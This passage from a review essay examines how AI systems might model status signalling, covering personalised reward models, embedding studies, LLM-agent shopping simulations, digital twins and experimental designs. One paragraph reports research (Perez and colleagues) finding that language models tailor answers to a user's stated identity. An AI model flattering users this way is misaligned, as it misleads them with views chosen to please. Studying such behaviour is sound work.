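| Written feedback | On whole conversations | On 44% of individual choices |

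The shared prompts let researchers compare groups on the same answers, which PRISM seldom does. The written reasons could be even more useful for finding symbolic motives. One rater praised an answer for its "measured advice" about a child's development, which sounds like a functional motive. If another wrote that her colleagues would laugh at an answer, that would be evidence of a symbolic motive that a slider could not record. However, raters may not know or admit such motives, as Veblen would have expected.

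Neither dataset varies who will see the chosen text, so the argument about *k* applies to both.

### A vector for each user

Personalised reward models use such data to learn a separate set of weights for each user. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, build on an earlier method called LoRe, and both methods follow the same steps:

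1. An existing reward model reads a prompt and an answer and turns them into a long vector, in this case of 4,096 numbers. Training leaves this part unchanged.
2. Training finds a small number of directions in that space, typically between 1 and 20, which all users share. Each answer gets a score on each direction.
3. Each user gets a weight for each direction. Multiplying weights by scores and adding the results gives the answer's value to that user.
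4. Training adjusts the directions and weights to fit the users' recorded choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into an average for the whole population and a personal adjustment. In symbols, with *e* for the answer's vector and *V* for the shared directions,

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, $\bar{w}$ is the average and $\delta_u$ is user *u*'s adjustment.

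Suppose there are two directions, one measuring formality and the other warmth. Answer A scores 2 for formality and 0 for warmth, and answer B scores 0 and 1. If the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, A's reward is 1 and B's is 0.5, so a typical user picks A 62% of the time. Maya's adjustment is −1 for formality and +0.5 for warmth, which makes her weights −0.5 and 1. A's reward is then −1 and B's is 1, so she picks A 12% of the time. Real directions don't come with such labels, and many different sets of directions make identical predictions.

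LoRe does not allow negative weights like Maya's, so with a single direction every user must like the same thing. DICE has a similar limitation because it pushes every user towards liking popularity. With negative weights, one direction can represent both a person who likes formality and a person who dislikes it.

### No measurable gain from the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on Community Alignment with 200 raters who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons. The existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly, and theirs about 67%. But the whole gain came from the population average. Setting every personal adjustment to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

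The adjustments were no more useful for new raters. After five comparisons from each new person, adding an adjustment made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the population average alone. The gap closed with more comparisons, but the adjustment never improved on the average. On PRISM too, a direction fitted to one participant predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

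A method that couldn't detect personal differences would have given the same result, so the researchers tested theirs on 60 artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. Users' own directions predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in PRISM's real data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method can therefore find strong and stable differences, but Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss weaker ones, or tastes that the underlying vectors don't represent well.

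They also traced LoRe's apparent success to a formatting difference in its published code. The code stored the winning answer as ordinary text and the losing answers as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the winner by its lack of brackets. Once the researchers formatted both sides alike, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. High personalisation accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the people involved.

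These results may differ from those of Zhang and colleagues' survey, in which people's choices varied so much, because the survey averaged each person's choices over prompts whose answers the researchers had picked to contrast a few broad values. In everyday comparisons, one answer is often just better than the other, and most raters will agree on which. People may also want different things on different occasions. If Maya prefers formal answers for work and casual ones for friends, a fixed adjustment fitted to all her choices would average the two preferences and come out close to zero.

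### Telling the model who will read it

Maya's weights are the same whoever will read the text, but her prompt can change. If she asks for a message to her manager and then for one to her friends, the reward model receives two different prompts and may score the same answer differently. So a personalised reward model's scores could in principle change with the audience even if its user vector stays the same.

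Suppose one of the shared directions measured how much an answer sounds like its intended readers. Maya wants her new team to accept her, so her weight on this direction would be positive. Her colleague Owen was moved to the same team against his will and wants to set himself apart from it, so his weight would be negative. If the readers changed from engineers to lawyers, the same two weights would favour different wording. This combination of direction and weights is much closer to the symbolic term than anything in DICE, because it represents both who the audience is and how the writer regards it.

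For this to work, the underlying vectors would have to represent how well an answer fits its readers. Reward models that read the whole prompt may do this to some extent. Training would also need choices that the same user made for different readers. PRISM and Community Alignment did not set out to collect these, and their raters mostly judged chatbot answers as replies to themselves. Without such choices, training has no evidence about how Maya's weight should differ from Owen's, and the penalty on large adjustments would keep both weights near the population average.

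Describing users in more detail would not fill this gap. *PEARL* (2026), a method for following preferences that change over time, represents each PRISM participant with 8 stated preferences and 32 learned numbers. None of these 40 values describes the people who will see her text. If she began writing for a different audience, a method like this might detect that its predictions had got worse, but it would probably model this as a change in her tastes.

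### The class of a word

Language models might also learn about audiences from the text they are trained on before anyone rates their answers. People write a great deal about who plays golf and who drinks cheap lager. In *The Geometry of Culture* (2019), Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans looked for associations between such tastes and class in word embeddings, which are vectors fitted so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. They subtracted the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich" and averaged over many similar pairs to get a direction from poverty to affluence. They then measured where words for things such as sports and kinds of music fell along it. The results broadly matched the associations Americans reported in a survey.

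They also applied the method to books from across the twentieth century. The markers of class kept changing, as Bertrand and Kamenica later found with brands, but the broad dimensions of class stayed fairly stable. Retraining a model on recent text could therefore help it track changes in what a good implies about its owner, at least once people have written about them.

Modern language models learn from far more text than these embeddings did, so they probably contain at least as many class associations. Tests of reward models give less clear evidence. One of Yang's datasets has questions about people who have low incomes or are badly dressed, and each question has a stereotyped answer and an alternative. With the "unknown" option removed, Beaver chose correctly on 43% of the income questions and 48% of the dress questions, while guessing would give about 50%. Beaver slightly preferred stereotyped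 answers across the whole dataset, but results this close to guessing may reflect a weak model more than any strong association between clothes and class.

### Groups as outsiders see them

What a model learns about a group from text may reflect outsiders' views, because the people who write about a group often don't belong to it. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked four language models to answer questions as members of various demographic groups, and compared the results with answers from real people. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined a group's members would say than to what the members said. They also varied less than the members' answers. The researchers suggest that online text seldom records who wrote it, so a model has trouble distinguishing what a group says from what others say about it. Training also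 rewards the most likely answer, which favours the typical member over the unusual one.

An outsider's view may help a model predict how strangers will interpret a signal. If the people who see Ines's red cap don't know the theatre, a model that has learned the same stereotypes they hold could estimate their beliefs about her quite well, even where the stereotypes are false.

If Ines wants to impress other theatre students, the same model is likely to fail. Insiders may see the red cap as something only first-years wear, and people outside the group rarely write about such distinctions. A model with an outsider's view would probably also have missed the obscure symbolism of the products in Schneider's experiments. A model that represents theatre students as all alike also can't account for their different feelings about looking like theatre students.

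### Answers that match the user

Assistants change their answers when users say who they are. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic put short biographies of invented users before questions about politics, philosophy and AI research. The models tended to give the answer expected of a person with that biography. On the philosophy and AI research questions, the largest model's answers matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Training on human feedback did not remove this tendency. These models are now several generations old, so the 90% figure may not apply to current assistants.

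Yang's reward models hardly responded to similar biographies, but Yang tested something different and harder. Perez and colleagues looked at the answers language models gave to a user, and an assistant can flatter a conservative user with a stereotype of what conservatives think. Yang checked whether describing a group brought a reward model's scores closer to that group's survey answers, which requires the right proportion of each opinion.

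Matching answers to a user's stated identity can also fail because people don't always want to sound like the groups they belong to. Suppose a conservative columnist tells an assistant her politics and asks it to improve an article for a liberal newspaper. She wants the paper's readers to find her fair-minded, so she may prefer a draft that concedes a point to liberals. If the assistant just makes the article more conservative because of her politics, it ignores the readers she is writing for.

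## Simulated shoppers that create their own status goods

An assistant that matches its answers to a user's politics has learned from text what people of a certain kind tend to say. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used this ability to simulate shoppers. They gave copies of a language model names, jobs and money, had them shop and go on dates, and recorded which goods became status symbols. If the method works, it could show how demand changes with the audience, even when all the real sales records come from a single audience.

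### Doing what people like me do

Many explanations of status goods rely on costly signalling, the idea that a signal is believable when people who lack the trait it signals would lose more than they gain by faking it. Suppose that being taken for rich adds 4 units of well-being, and that paying for a certain watch takes away 1 unit from a rich person and 10 from a poor person. Only rich people will buy the watch, so observers can treat it as a sign of wealth. If the price falls until buying the watch takes away only 3 units from a poor person, poor people will buy it too, and it will no longer show who is rich.

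Cross and colleagues object that a signal doesn't need to be costly, and that a costly thing isn't necessarily a signal. Accents, slang and team colours cost almost nothing, but they can be reliable because groups punish people they catch faking. Expensive goods can also go out of fashion while still expensive. Costly signalling can explain why a man keeps wearing a necktie once everyone expects one, but not why they expect a necktie rather than a sash, or why a society settles on one of several watches at the same price.

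Their alternative comes from *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024). In this theory, people act through what Leibo and colleagues call predictive pattern completion: somewhat like a language model writing text, they take in the situation so far and produce a likely continuation. In the simulation, a program asks each simulated shopper three questions: what the situation is, who the shopper is, and how someone like that would normally act in it.

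The answers depend on what the person has seen others do. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as behaviour people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, a sanction as any expression of approval or disapproval, and a norm as behaviour that a widely shared pattern of sanctions encourages. They present this as a useful way to model people, not as a claim about how brains work.

Cross and colleagues turn the theory into a prediction. If *a* is an act that signals status, *c* is the situation and *m* is a set of memories of other people's signals, then

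$$P(a \mid c, m) > P(a \mid c)$$

so seeing status goods makes people more likely to buy them. Nothing in this formula represents cost or a wish to impress. It describes conformity at least as well as it describes a symbolic preference, since a person could copy a display without caring what it says about her.

### Fifty residents of Los Angeles

The simulation has 50 shoppers, or agents, all run on Google's language model Gemma-3-27B. Each has an invented biography set in Los Angeles, one cheap item of clothing and some cash, drawn from a distribution with a mean of about $500 for the poor and over $100,000 for the rich. A program called Concordia stores each agent's experiences as text and feeds memories back into the model's prompt. Five simulated days then follow the same routine:

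1. *Market.* The agents bid for food, clothing, gadgets and accessories in five rounds of trading, and a clearing house sets prices from their bids and the sellers' offers. Goods come in three quality tiers with different prices and advertisements. The top tier includes Chanel handbags, Rolex watches and Labubu, a plush doll that became an international craze in 2025.
2. *Daily life.* The program writes three events for each agent, such as something that happened at work. It also tells agents who have no food that they are starving, which gives them a reason to buy more than watches.
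3. *Dates.* The program pairs each agent with a new partner of the opposite sex. Each reads a description of the place and of one thing the other is wearing, picked at random from the other's clothes and accessories. They talk for 80 turns and then reflect on the date.

In the control condition, agents have the same 25 rounds of trading but no daily events or dates. Cross and colleagues also tried daily events without dates and got results similar to the control, so the dates seem to account for the difference. They ran each condition ten times:

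| Condition | Status goods as a share of purchases | Status goods as a share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no social life | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, dates, prices unable to rise | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no social life | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

With real brands, the difference in purchases was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). This shows that the result is repeatable with Gemma, but not that other language models would behave the same way. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that models differ and that their responses lack diversity.

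They also present the results as evidence that status signalling comes from learned conventions and not from utility functions, but the shares of bids are consistent with both explanations. If we treat the shares as probabilities, going from 12% to 31% is the same, in the Bradley-Terry formula, as adding 1.19 to the utility of status goods. An economist could model that increase as a symbolic term in the utility function that depends on what the shopper remembers, and the model would fit the totals equally well.

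In a run the paper presents as representative, the lowest asking prices for the Chanel bag and the Labubu doll rose sharply after the first dates. Without social life, the bag's price drifted down and the doll's stayed flat. The paper treats these asking prices as a measure of value even when nobody is buying. The goods whose prices rose most varied from run to run.

### More dolls at higher prices

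To find out how demand responded to price, Cross and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of quantity and price:

$$\ln Q = \alpha + \varepsilon \ln P$$

The slope ε is the price elasticity, roughly the percentage change in quantity that goes with a 1% higher price. The last column below works out what each slope implies for a price 10% higher:

| Goods | Elasticity | Change in quantity |
|---|---|---|
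| Food | −3.08 | −25% |
| Gadgets | −4.22 | −33% |
| Low-quality clothing and accessories | −12.27 | −69% |
| Mid- and high-quality clothing and accessories | −6.64 | −47% |
| Labubu doll | +1.45 | +15% |

Cross and colleagues call the doll's positive slope a "textbook signature" of a Veblen good. But a positive slope can appear even when higher prices reduce demand. Suppose the doll costs $30 on Monday, when agents would buy 10 at that price or 5 at $60. After a week of dates, the doll costs $60, and agents would buy 20 at that price or 40 at $30. Recorded sales rise from 10 at $30 to 20 at $60, an elasticity of +1, although doubling the price on either day would have halved sales.

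Cross and colleagues recognise this problem and tested the direction of causation by stopping prices from rising. Agents then bought more status goods, so rising prices had been holding demand back. They conclude that hype drove demand, which drove up prices. That reading is reasonable, but it undermines the Veblen label because it describes Leibenstein's bandwagon effect in a market with limited supply.

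The +1.45 result is also fragile. The market had at least a dozen items, and the paper mentions no correction for testing them all. Better clothing and accessories as a group had a strongly negative slope. Language models can also respond oddly to prices without any social interaction. In an experiment by Gui and Toubia, described in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini became more likely to buy as prices rose and then less likely, whereas people's demand fell throughout. The control condition can't rule out a similar response to the doll's price, because that price hardly moved there.

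Even the ordinary slopes depend heavily on the simulator. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), simulated buyers purchased 64.8% of the time at a 10% discount and 56.6% of the time at a 10% premium. That implies an elasticity of about −0.7, compared with −3 to −12 in the table.

The fixed-price test kept the costly signal in place, because the program held each item at its starting price and a Rolex still cost far more than a cheap T-shirt. Cross and colleagues say the test removed that signal, and so they also take the result as evidence against costly signalling. The result shows that demand didn't need rising prices, but it provides little evidence about whether demand depended on high ones. A better test would have assigned prices to invented goods at random, so that the same watch cost $20 in some runs and $5,000 in others.

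### Invented brands with expensive names

Gemma was trained on a lot of text about Chanel, so it might have favoured the handbag because of the brand's reputation. To check, Cross and colleagues replaced the real goods with invented ones, such as a "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" and an "Auric Meridian Watch". Dates raised the invented goods' share of purchases by 11 percentage points, compared with 14 for real brands. The effect therefore doesn't depend on Gemma recognising a particular name.

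Cross and colleagues go further and say that agents learned to value "arbitrary symbols", but the invented goods kept the originals' price points and had similar advertisements. Someone who had never heard of Serrurier could guess from the price, the wording and the French-sounding name that it was a luxury brand, and so could Gemma. The agents therefore needed to learn very little from one another to identify the status goods. In the control condition, invented status goods attracted 19% of bids, compared with 12% for real ones.

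### Posts, donations and banner colours

If precedent makes agents copy displays of wealth, it should make them copy other displays too. Cross and colleagues tested this by replacing the market with short scenarios. In one, an agent saw a politically charged video, such as an activist condemning restrictions on gender-affirming care, and a harmless one, such as cake decorating, and could repost either or do nothing. Without social life, agents reposted the political video 29% of the time and did nothing 69% of the time. With dates and visible consequences, they reposted it 42% of the time and did nothing 57% of the time. They hardly ever reposted the harmless video.

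In another type of scenario, agents could make a large public donation, a small anonymous one or none. The share of large public donations rose from 26% to 35% when agents had a social life. But the scenarios varied size and publicity together. One, for example, offered a choice between giving $365 and having one's name read on air, or giving $20 anonymously. An agent that had become more generous would make the same choice as one that wanted credit, and distinguishing them would have required a large anonymous option.

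The program also wrote reactions to visible choices. An agent that donated publicly might read that a friend called the gift "Incredibly generous!" An agent that reposted a political video might gain likes or lose a childhood friend as a follower. Agents in the control condition got no such feedback. Some of the difference may therefore come from rewards the researchers built into the scenarios rather than from anything the agents worked out among themselves.

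The last two scenarios came closest to arbitrary markers. Agents chose a social media banner from five colours and decided how to take their coffee. Cross and colleagues compared the Los Angeles agents with agents whose biographies were set in Kerala, in southern India. In Los Angeles, banner choices were spread widely, and social life shifted them towards green and away from violet. In Kerala, more than 70% chose green, and social life raised that share further. The Los Angeles agents favoured oat milk and black coffee, and social life increased the share choosing black. The Kerala agents mostly chose cow's milk.

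Cross and colleagues describe this as path dependence, in which chance early events determine which convention a group adopts. Repeated runs of the same group should then turn out differently. If all five colours were equally good, one run might settle on red and the next on amber, and each colour would average about 20% over many runs. A consistent shift towards green suggests instead that social interaction amplified a bias already present in Gemma. The cow's milk result agrees with a survey of Indian coffee drinkers that the paper cites, but the green banner result has no such check and may only reflect how often people write about Kerala's greenery.

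### Seen, discussed or merely mentioned

Adding dates changed several things at once. An agent and its partner could now see what each other owned and talk about clothes, and the names of goods appeared more often in Gemma's prompt for its next bid. Language models tend to repeat what is in their prompts, so these mentions alone might explain part of the effect. An automatic classifier found that 85.6% of the dates touched on fashion and 48.8% mentioned specific items.

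Repetition in the prompt is a different explanation from the weight of precedent, because a precedent is something another person did and a repeated word need not be. Defenders of the theory could reply that the weight of precedent is itself a kind of repetition. But if agents wanted handbags just as much after reading a warehouse inventory that named them equally often, the dates would be unnecessary.

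Three extra conditions would help separate these explanations. In the first, agents would read the inventory without going on dates. In the second, agents would wear a uniform on dates but their partners would not. In the third, only the partners would wear the uniform. If the inventory alone produced the full effect, the explanation would be repetition. If the effect appeared only when an agent's own clothes were visible, that would be good evidence of something like a symbolic preference.

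The existing records could partly test whether repetition alone raised demand. Every agent started with a cheap garment, so many of the early dates must have put one on display. If repetition were enough, demand for cheap clothes should have risen too, but the paper doesn't report whether it did. A Beanie Baby, included as a cheap substitute for the Labubu, rose from $9 to $200 in the representative run, so a good didn't have to start out expensive for its price to rise sharply. However, the price of a MacBook also climbed steeply in that run, even though the program never showed gadgets on dates. Cross and colleagues didn't see the MacBook's price climb like this in any other run.

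Experiments with people can separate the effect of seeing what others buy from the effect of being seen buying. Freer and colleagues showed all 224 participants what their peers had spent on decals, but revealed who had spent it in only half of the sessions. In the first ten rounds, being identifiable added about 0.9 tokens to average spending of roughly 3, but the standard error was about 0.8, so the difference could easily be chance. People may therefore also respond more to what others have than to being watched, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of seeing peers' spending, because every participant saw it.

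Agents had little control over how others saw them, because the program picked the visible item at random. An agent with a Rolex and its original cheap shirt would show the Rolex on only half of its dates. It couldn't choose to wear the watch for a banker but not for a monk. An agent's purchases are therefore a poor guide to what it would have chosen to display to a particular audience.

The agents' conversations don't reveal a motive either. They seldom boasted about wealth. They most often discussed authenticity, psychology and criticism of society, and one couple started with a childhood trip to Disneyland and went on to late-stage capitalism. Cross and colleagues interpret this as a subtler display of status, in which agents set themselves apart from mindless consumers. Bourdieu might have agreed, but if buying a Chanel bag and denouncing consumerism are both signalling, hardly any conversation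 could be evidence against the theory.

### The handbag that kept its value

In a second test, Cross and colleagues extended the simulation by five days and added "influencer" agents told to criticize the established luxury goods as inauthentic and praise new ones. The new goods were "hipster" items, such as a vintage film camera, in some runs and streetwear in others.

The praise worked. In one hipster run, the camera attracted 54 bids on day 10, more than any other item, and sold for between $3,150 and $6,100. In a streetwear run, a limited-edition trainer sold for up to $3,400 while the hipster goods stayed flat. The comparison shows that novelty alone wasn't enough to make a good desirable.

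But the disparagement didn't work. The Chanel bag still traded for $2,000 to $3,900 in both conditions. Cross and colleagues suggest that older memories favouring the bag outweighed the newer criticism, and that a longer simulation might show a decline. Repetition is a simpler explanation, since an influencer who complains about a Chanel bag still puts "Chanel" into the listener's memory.

The test also didn't recreate the conditions under which students gave up their wristbands. Those students reacted to who had started wearing them, while the agents only heard criticism. The students could also stop wearing a wristband they still owned, an option the agents didn't have with a handbag. Costly signalling arguably explains this case better. In a 1995 model of fashion by the economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer, which Cross and colleagues discuss, people abandon a design once lower-status buyers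 have adopted it and it no longer signals status.

The paper describes the new trends as subcultures, but each run promoted only one of them. A subculture has to differ from a mainstream or a rival group. No run included both hipsters and streetwear fans, so the simulation couldn't show either group avoiding what the other wore.

### What the model already knew

Invented brand names can't remove everything Gemma learned about status in training. Veblen's and Bourdieu's ideas are common on the web, as are many stories in which someone compliments a handbag. The agents may have raised their bids because Gemma had learned how such stories usually go.

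*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes this objection to a different simulation, in which pairs of agents earned points for picking the same word and whole populations came to agree on one. Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's instructions to 14 language models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many also predicted the final agreement. The agents might therefore have been reproducing published findings.

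Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who designed the simulation, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked models about the game, every answer described a two-player contest, not a population. The models advised sticking with the first word that succeeded, which would have made wider agreement harder because different pairs succeed with different words. Small groups of committed agents could also overturn an established word, which wouldn't happen if the models were following a script.

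Much of this defence depends on the game's options being interchangeable, so that nothing in the training data indicates which one should win. The handbags certainly weren't interchangeable. The banner colours in Cross and colleagues' simulation were supposed to be, but the Kerala agents' preference for green suggests that they weren't either.

Cross and colleagues concede that there is "some train-test set contamination". They point to the Labubu as evidence that the model can do more than recall its training data, since the global craze came after Gemma's main training data. But they already knew about the craze when they put the doll in the market, so its success wasn't a forecast. A Beanie Baby also rose to 22 times its starting price in the same market, with no such craze to match. A real forecast would mean picking, from a list of obscure toys, the one that will take off next year.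 Cross and colleagues leave this kind of forecasting to future work.

They have released their code, but there appears to be no published replication or direct criticism of the simulation so far.

### Real people and their digital twins

The simulated shoppers don't represent real individuals, so nobody can check an agent's bids against those of a human counterpart. The strongest evidence on how closely agents match individual people comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues. They built "digital twins" of real Americans by giving the language model GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then asked 1,784 of these people and their twins new questions in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes.

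On average, the twins' answers correlated with the people's at only 0.20. The researchers also measured accuracy, which is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
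| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers about a person to 14 demographic facts therefore barely improved the model's accuracy, though it helped the model rank people relative to one another. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results overall. Cross and colleagues' agents ran on a smaller model and had shorter, invented biographies, so there is little reason to expect them to be more lifelike as individuals.

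Two of the twins' faults matter especially for status. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a simulated market, agents that are too alike would probably copy one another too readily, which could make trends spread too fast. Cross and colleagues admit that their agents settle on status goods in five days, while real societies can take months or years, but they attribute this to the agents' simple memories. The twins also matched people less well on questions where some answers make a better impression than others, and they tended to pick the respectable answer, so they may be bad models of shoppers who want a Rolex for show.

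One of the 19 studies dealt with luxury goods. Giving an item a digital passport, a record that certifies it, raised its perceived value for people but not for their twins. Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins may fail to capture symbolic consumption. The evidence for this is indirect, since buyers may also value a passport because it protects against fakes and helps with resale.

Language models have both overestimated and underestimated what people would spend. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) examined how often people would buy small treats at various prices. At 300 yuan, a language model with no special training predicted 1.2 purchases per person a month, while the survey answers of 97 real people implied 0.3. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a laptop study in which the older model GPT-3.5 estimated the value of extra storage and memory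 at only 64% to 90% of what people would pay. Accuracy also varies with the model used to simulate people, ranging from 0.55 to 0.69 on a single pricing study in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026).

None of these comparisons tests the dating simulation's central result, which is how much more simulated shoppers spend on status goods once they have a social life. The nearest human evidence is perhaps from the Indonesian bank, whose customers accepted the upgrade more often when it came with the platinum card. Status raised demand there too, but the two increases can't be compared, because the bank experiment changed the symbol and kept the audience the same, while the simulation changed the audience and kept the symbol the same.

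Training on real transactions can make simulated customers more accurate. The two versions of *MALLES* (2026), a market simulator trained this way, predicted purchase decisions in 1,000 sampled sales records with hit rates of 70% and 77.5%. But sales records seldom show who else saw the purchase. A simulator fitted to them could learn how often people buy a handbag but still have to rely on the language model's earlier training to guess whether they would want it if nobody else could see it.

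## Data and methods that could measure symbolic preference

A shop or platform can randomly decide which choices other people will see, then estimate the symbolic term by comparing the seen choices with the unseen ones. This avoids guessing how people would choose if nobody could see them.

### Choosing with and without an audience

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one item's lead over another equals the log-odds of choosing it, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In public, the lead has a functional and a symbolic part. If the symbolic part is zero in private, subtracting the private log-odds from the public ones leaves

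$$\log\frac{p_{\text{public}}}{1-p_{\text{public}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{private}}}{1-p_{\text{private}}} = s(A; a, g) - s(B; a, g)$$

For the two jackets, the probabilities of 0.73 in public and 0.27 in private correspond to log-odds of 1 and −1. The difference of 2 is jacket A's symbolic value in the example. The private choices fix the functional lead, which rules out moving an arbitrary amount *k* between the functional and symbolic parts.

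This only works if experimenters assign visibility at random, because people who choose private settings may have different tastes. Choosers have to know who will see their choices, unlike the many X users who hadn't heard that their likes were private. Private choices also have to stay private when the item is used. Coworkers will see a jacket bought in secret if the buyer wears it to work, so the method suits songs, films and snacks better than clothes. For clothes, experimenters would have to vary the symbol itself, as the Indonesian bank did with its cards.

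People also have to choose with equal care in private and in public. Suppose a listener has a functional lead of 1 for one song over another and no symbolic motive, so she picks it 73% of the time when alone. If she concentrates harder when someone is watching, her choices might follow her taste more closely, and she might pick the song 88% of the time, as though the lead had doubled. Subtracting the private lead from the public one would then give a symbolic lead of 1 that doesn't exist. Experimenters could check for this by including pairs that nobody uses to impress anyone, such as two brands of dish soap. If those choices also become more consistent in public, the experimenters can estimate the effect of the extra care and correct for it.

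### Changing the owners as well

Varying the audience shows how much an item's symbolic value is worth today. Predicting what happens when a new group takes the item up requires variation in its owners too. The table applies both kinds of variation to jacket A, with log-odds in brackets:

| | Before the disliked group adopts A | After |
|---|---|---|
| In public | 0.73 (1) | 0.12 (−2) |
| In private | 0.27 (−1) | 0.27 (−1) |

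The log-odds fall by 3 in public and stay the same in private, so the drop comes from the audience. The comparison also works in the common case where other people's purchases give information about quality. If the new owners' enthusiasm convinced everyone that A was well made and added 0.5 to its functional value, the log-odds would fall by 2.5 in public and rise by 0.5 in private, and the difference between the two changes would still be 3.

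Experimenters usually can't control who buys a jacket, but they can control who is told who buys it, as the bank did with its lower income threshold for platinum cards. To learn how buyers respond to each group, experimenters would need true reports about several groups, including some that the buyers admire. Berger and Heath's junk food experiment combined both kinds of variation, but on a very small scale.

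### How many people an experiment needs

The sample size depends on the size of the effect. Suppose half of people choose an item in private and experimenters want to be able to detect a rise to 55% in public. By convention they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

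or about 3,120 altogether. A five-point change from 50% corresponds to a symbolic lead of 0.20, compared with about 0.52 for the platinum card. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many people.

Adding the owners makes the experiment much larger. Experimenters would need about 3,130 people in each of the table's four cells, or about 12,500 in total, to detect a five-point difference between a new group's effect in public and its effect in private.

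Fewer participants are needed if the same people choose in both conditions. If 10% of people switch to the item when others are watching and 5% switch away from it, about 470 people are enough to detect the five-point change. Experimenters can also see that some people switched in each direction, which an average conceals. But people who face the same choice twice may guess the purpose or try to be consistent, so experimenters would have to separate the two choices by a few weeks and hide them among other choices.

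On a social platform, one person's setting can affect other people. If X had hidden the likes of a random half of its users, the other half would have seen fewer of their friends' likes and might have formed a different idea of what was normal. Assigning whole communities to one condition avoids this problem but requires a larger sample, because members of a community tend to make similar choices. With 50 people in each community and a correlation of 0.02 between members' choices, the number of people needed per condition almost doubles, to about 3,090. A large platform could recruit that many in minutes, but few laboratories could.

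### What people would pay to be seen

Researchers can ask people to put a price on having an audience, instead of inferring its value from their choices. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) did this for exercise and charitable work in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*. For the charity experiments, they recruited students from a Boston University class, students at a laboratory in Berkeley and online workers from the recruitment site Prolific.

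Participants earned points in a task that required effort, under three conditions. In one, their points became donations to charity and nobody else learned their scores. In another, the scores were still anonymous, but participants also earned money for themselves. In the third, the points became donations only, and the other participants might see the scores.

Before starting, each participant answered 18 questions about having her score revealed to the others. The first asked how much she would pay, or would need to be paid, to have it revealed if it fell between 0 and 100, and later questions asked about higher ranges. Her answers affected whether the others would see her actual score, and the rules made honest answers the best strategy. The answers therefore gave a curve for each participant, showing how much recognition was worth to her at each level of performance.

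Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of the charity experiments and corrected two small coding errors. The table uses the corrected figures, and its last three rows come from working out the fitted curves at three scores:

| | Online workers | Berkeley students | Boston University class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 968 | 384 | 118 |
| Average score, anonymous and without personal pay | 808 | 990 | 816 |
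| Points added by possible recognition | 104 | 135 | 116 |
| Points added by personal pay | 186 | 177 | 132 |
| Value of revealing a score of 500 | −$0.05 | −$1.53 | −$3.47 |
| Value of revealing a score of 1,000 | $0.45 | $0.06 | −$1.76 |
| Value of revealing a score of 1,500 | $0.77 | $1.45 | $0.07 |

The possibility of recognition raised scores by 13% or 14% in every sample, though the Boston estimate is imprecise. A model trained on effort alone would wrongly treat the three groups as feeling much the same about being seen. Based on the prices, an online worker with the average anonymous score would have gained about $0.28 from having it revealed, while a member of the Boston class would have lost about $2.40. Effort misses this difference because it depends on how steeply the value of recognition rises with the score, and people work harder whether they are earning pride or escaping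 shame. Whether they would want an audience depends on whether that value is positive or negative at their score.

The curves Fries fitted to each participant also varied considerably in shape. The online workers were the least sensitive to recognition and the class was the most sensitive, plausibly because being seen by classmates matters more than being seen by strangers on the internet. The size of the group seems to matter less. Some online workers were in groups of 15 and others in groups of 300, and neither size detectably changed the effect of recognition. But the margins of error were about 60 points either way, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

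Correcting the coding errors didn't change the paper's conclusions. It did show that the order of the rounds probably affected scores in two of the three samples, and that the value of recognition levelled off faster among online workers than first reported. Fries also applied a different test of whether a person's 18 answers made sense together, which 164 online workers failed, compared with 42 under the original test. The effect of recognition on effort appeared under both tests.

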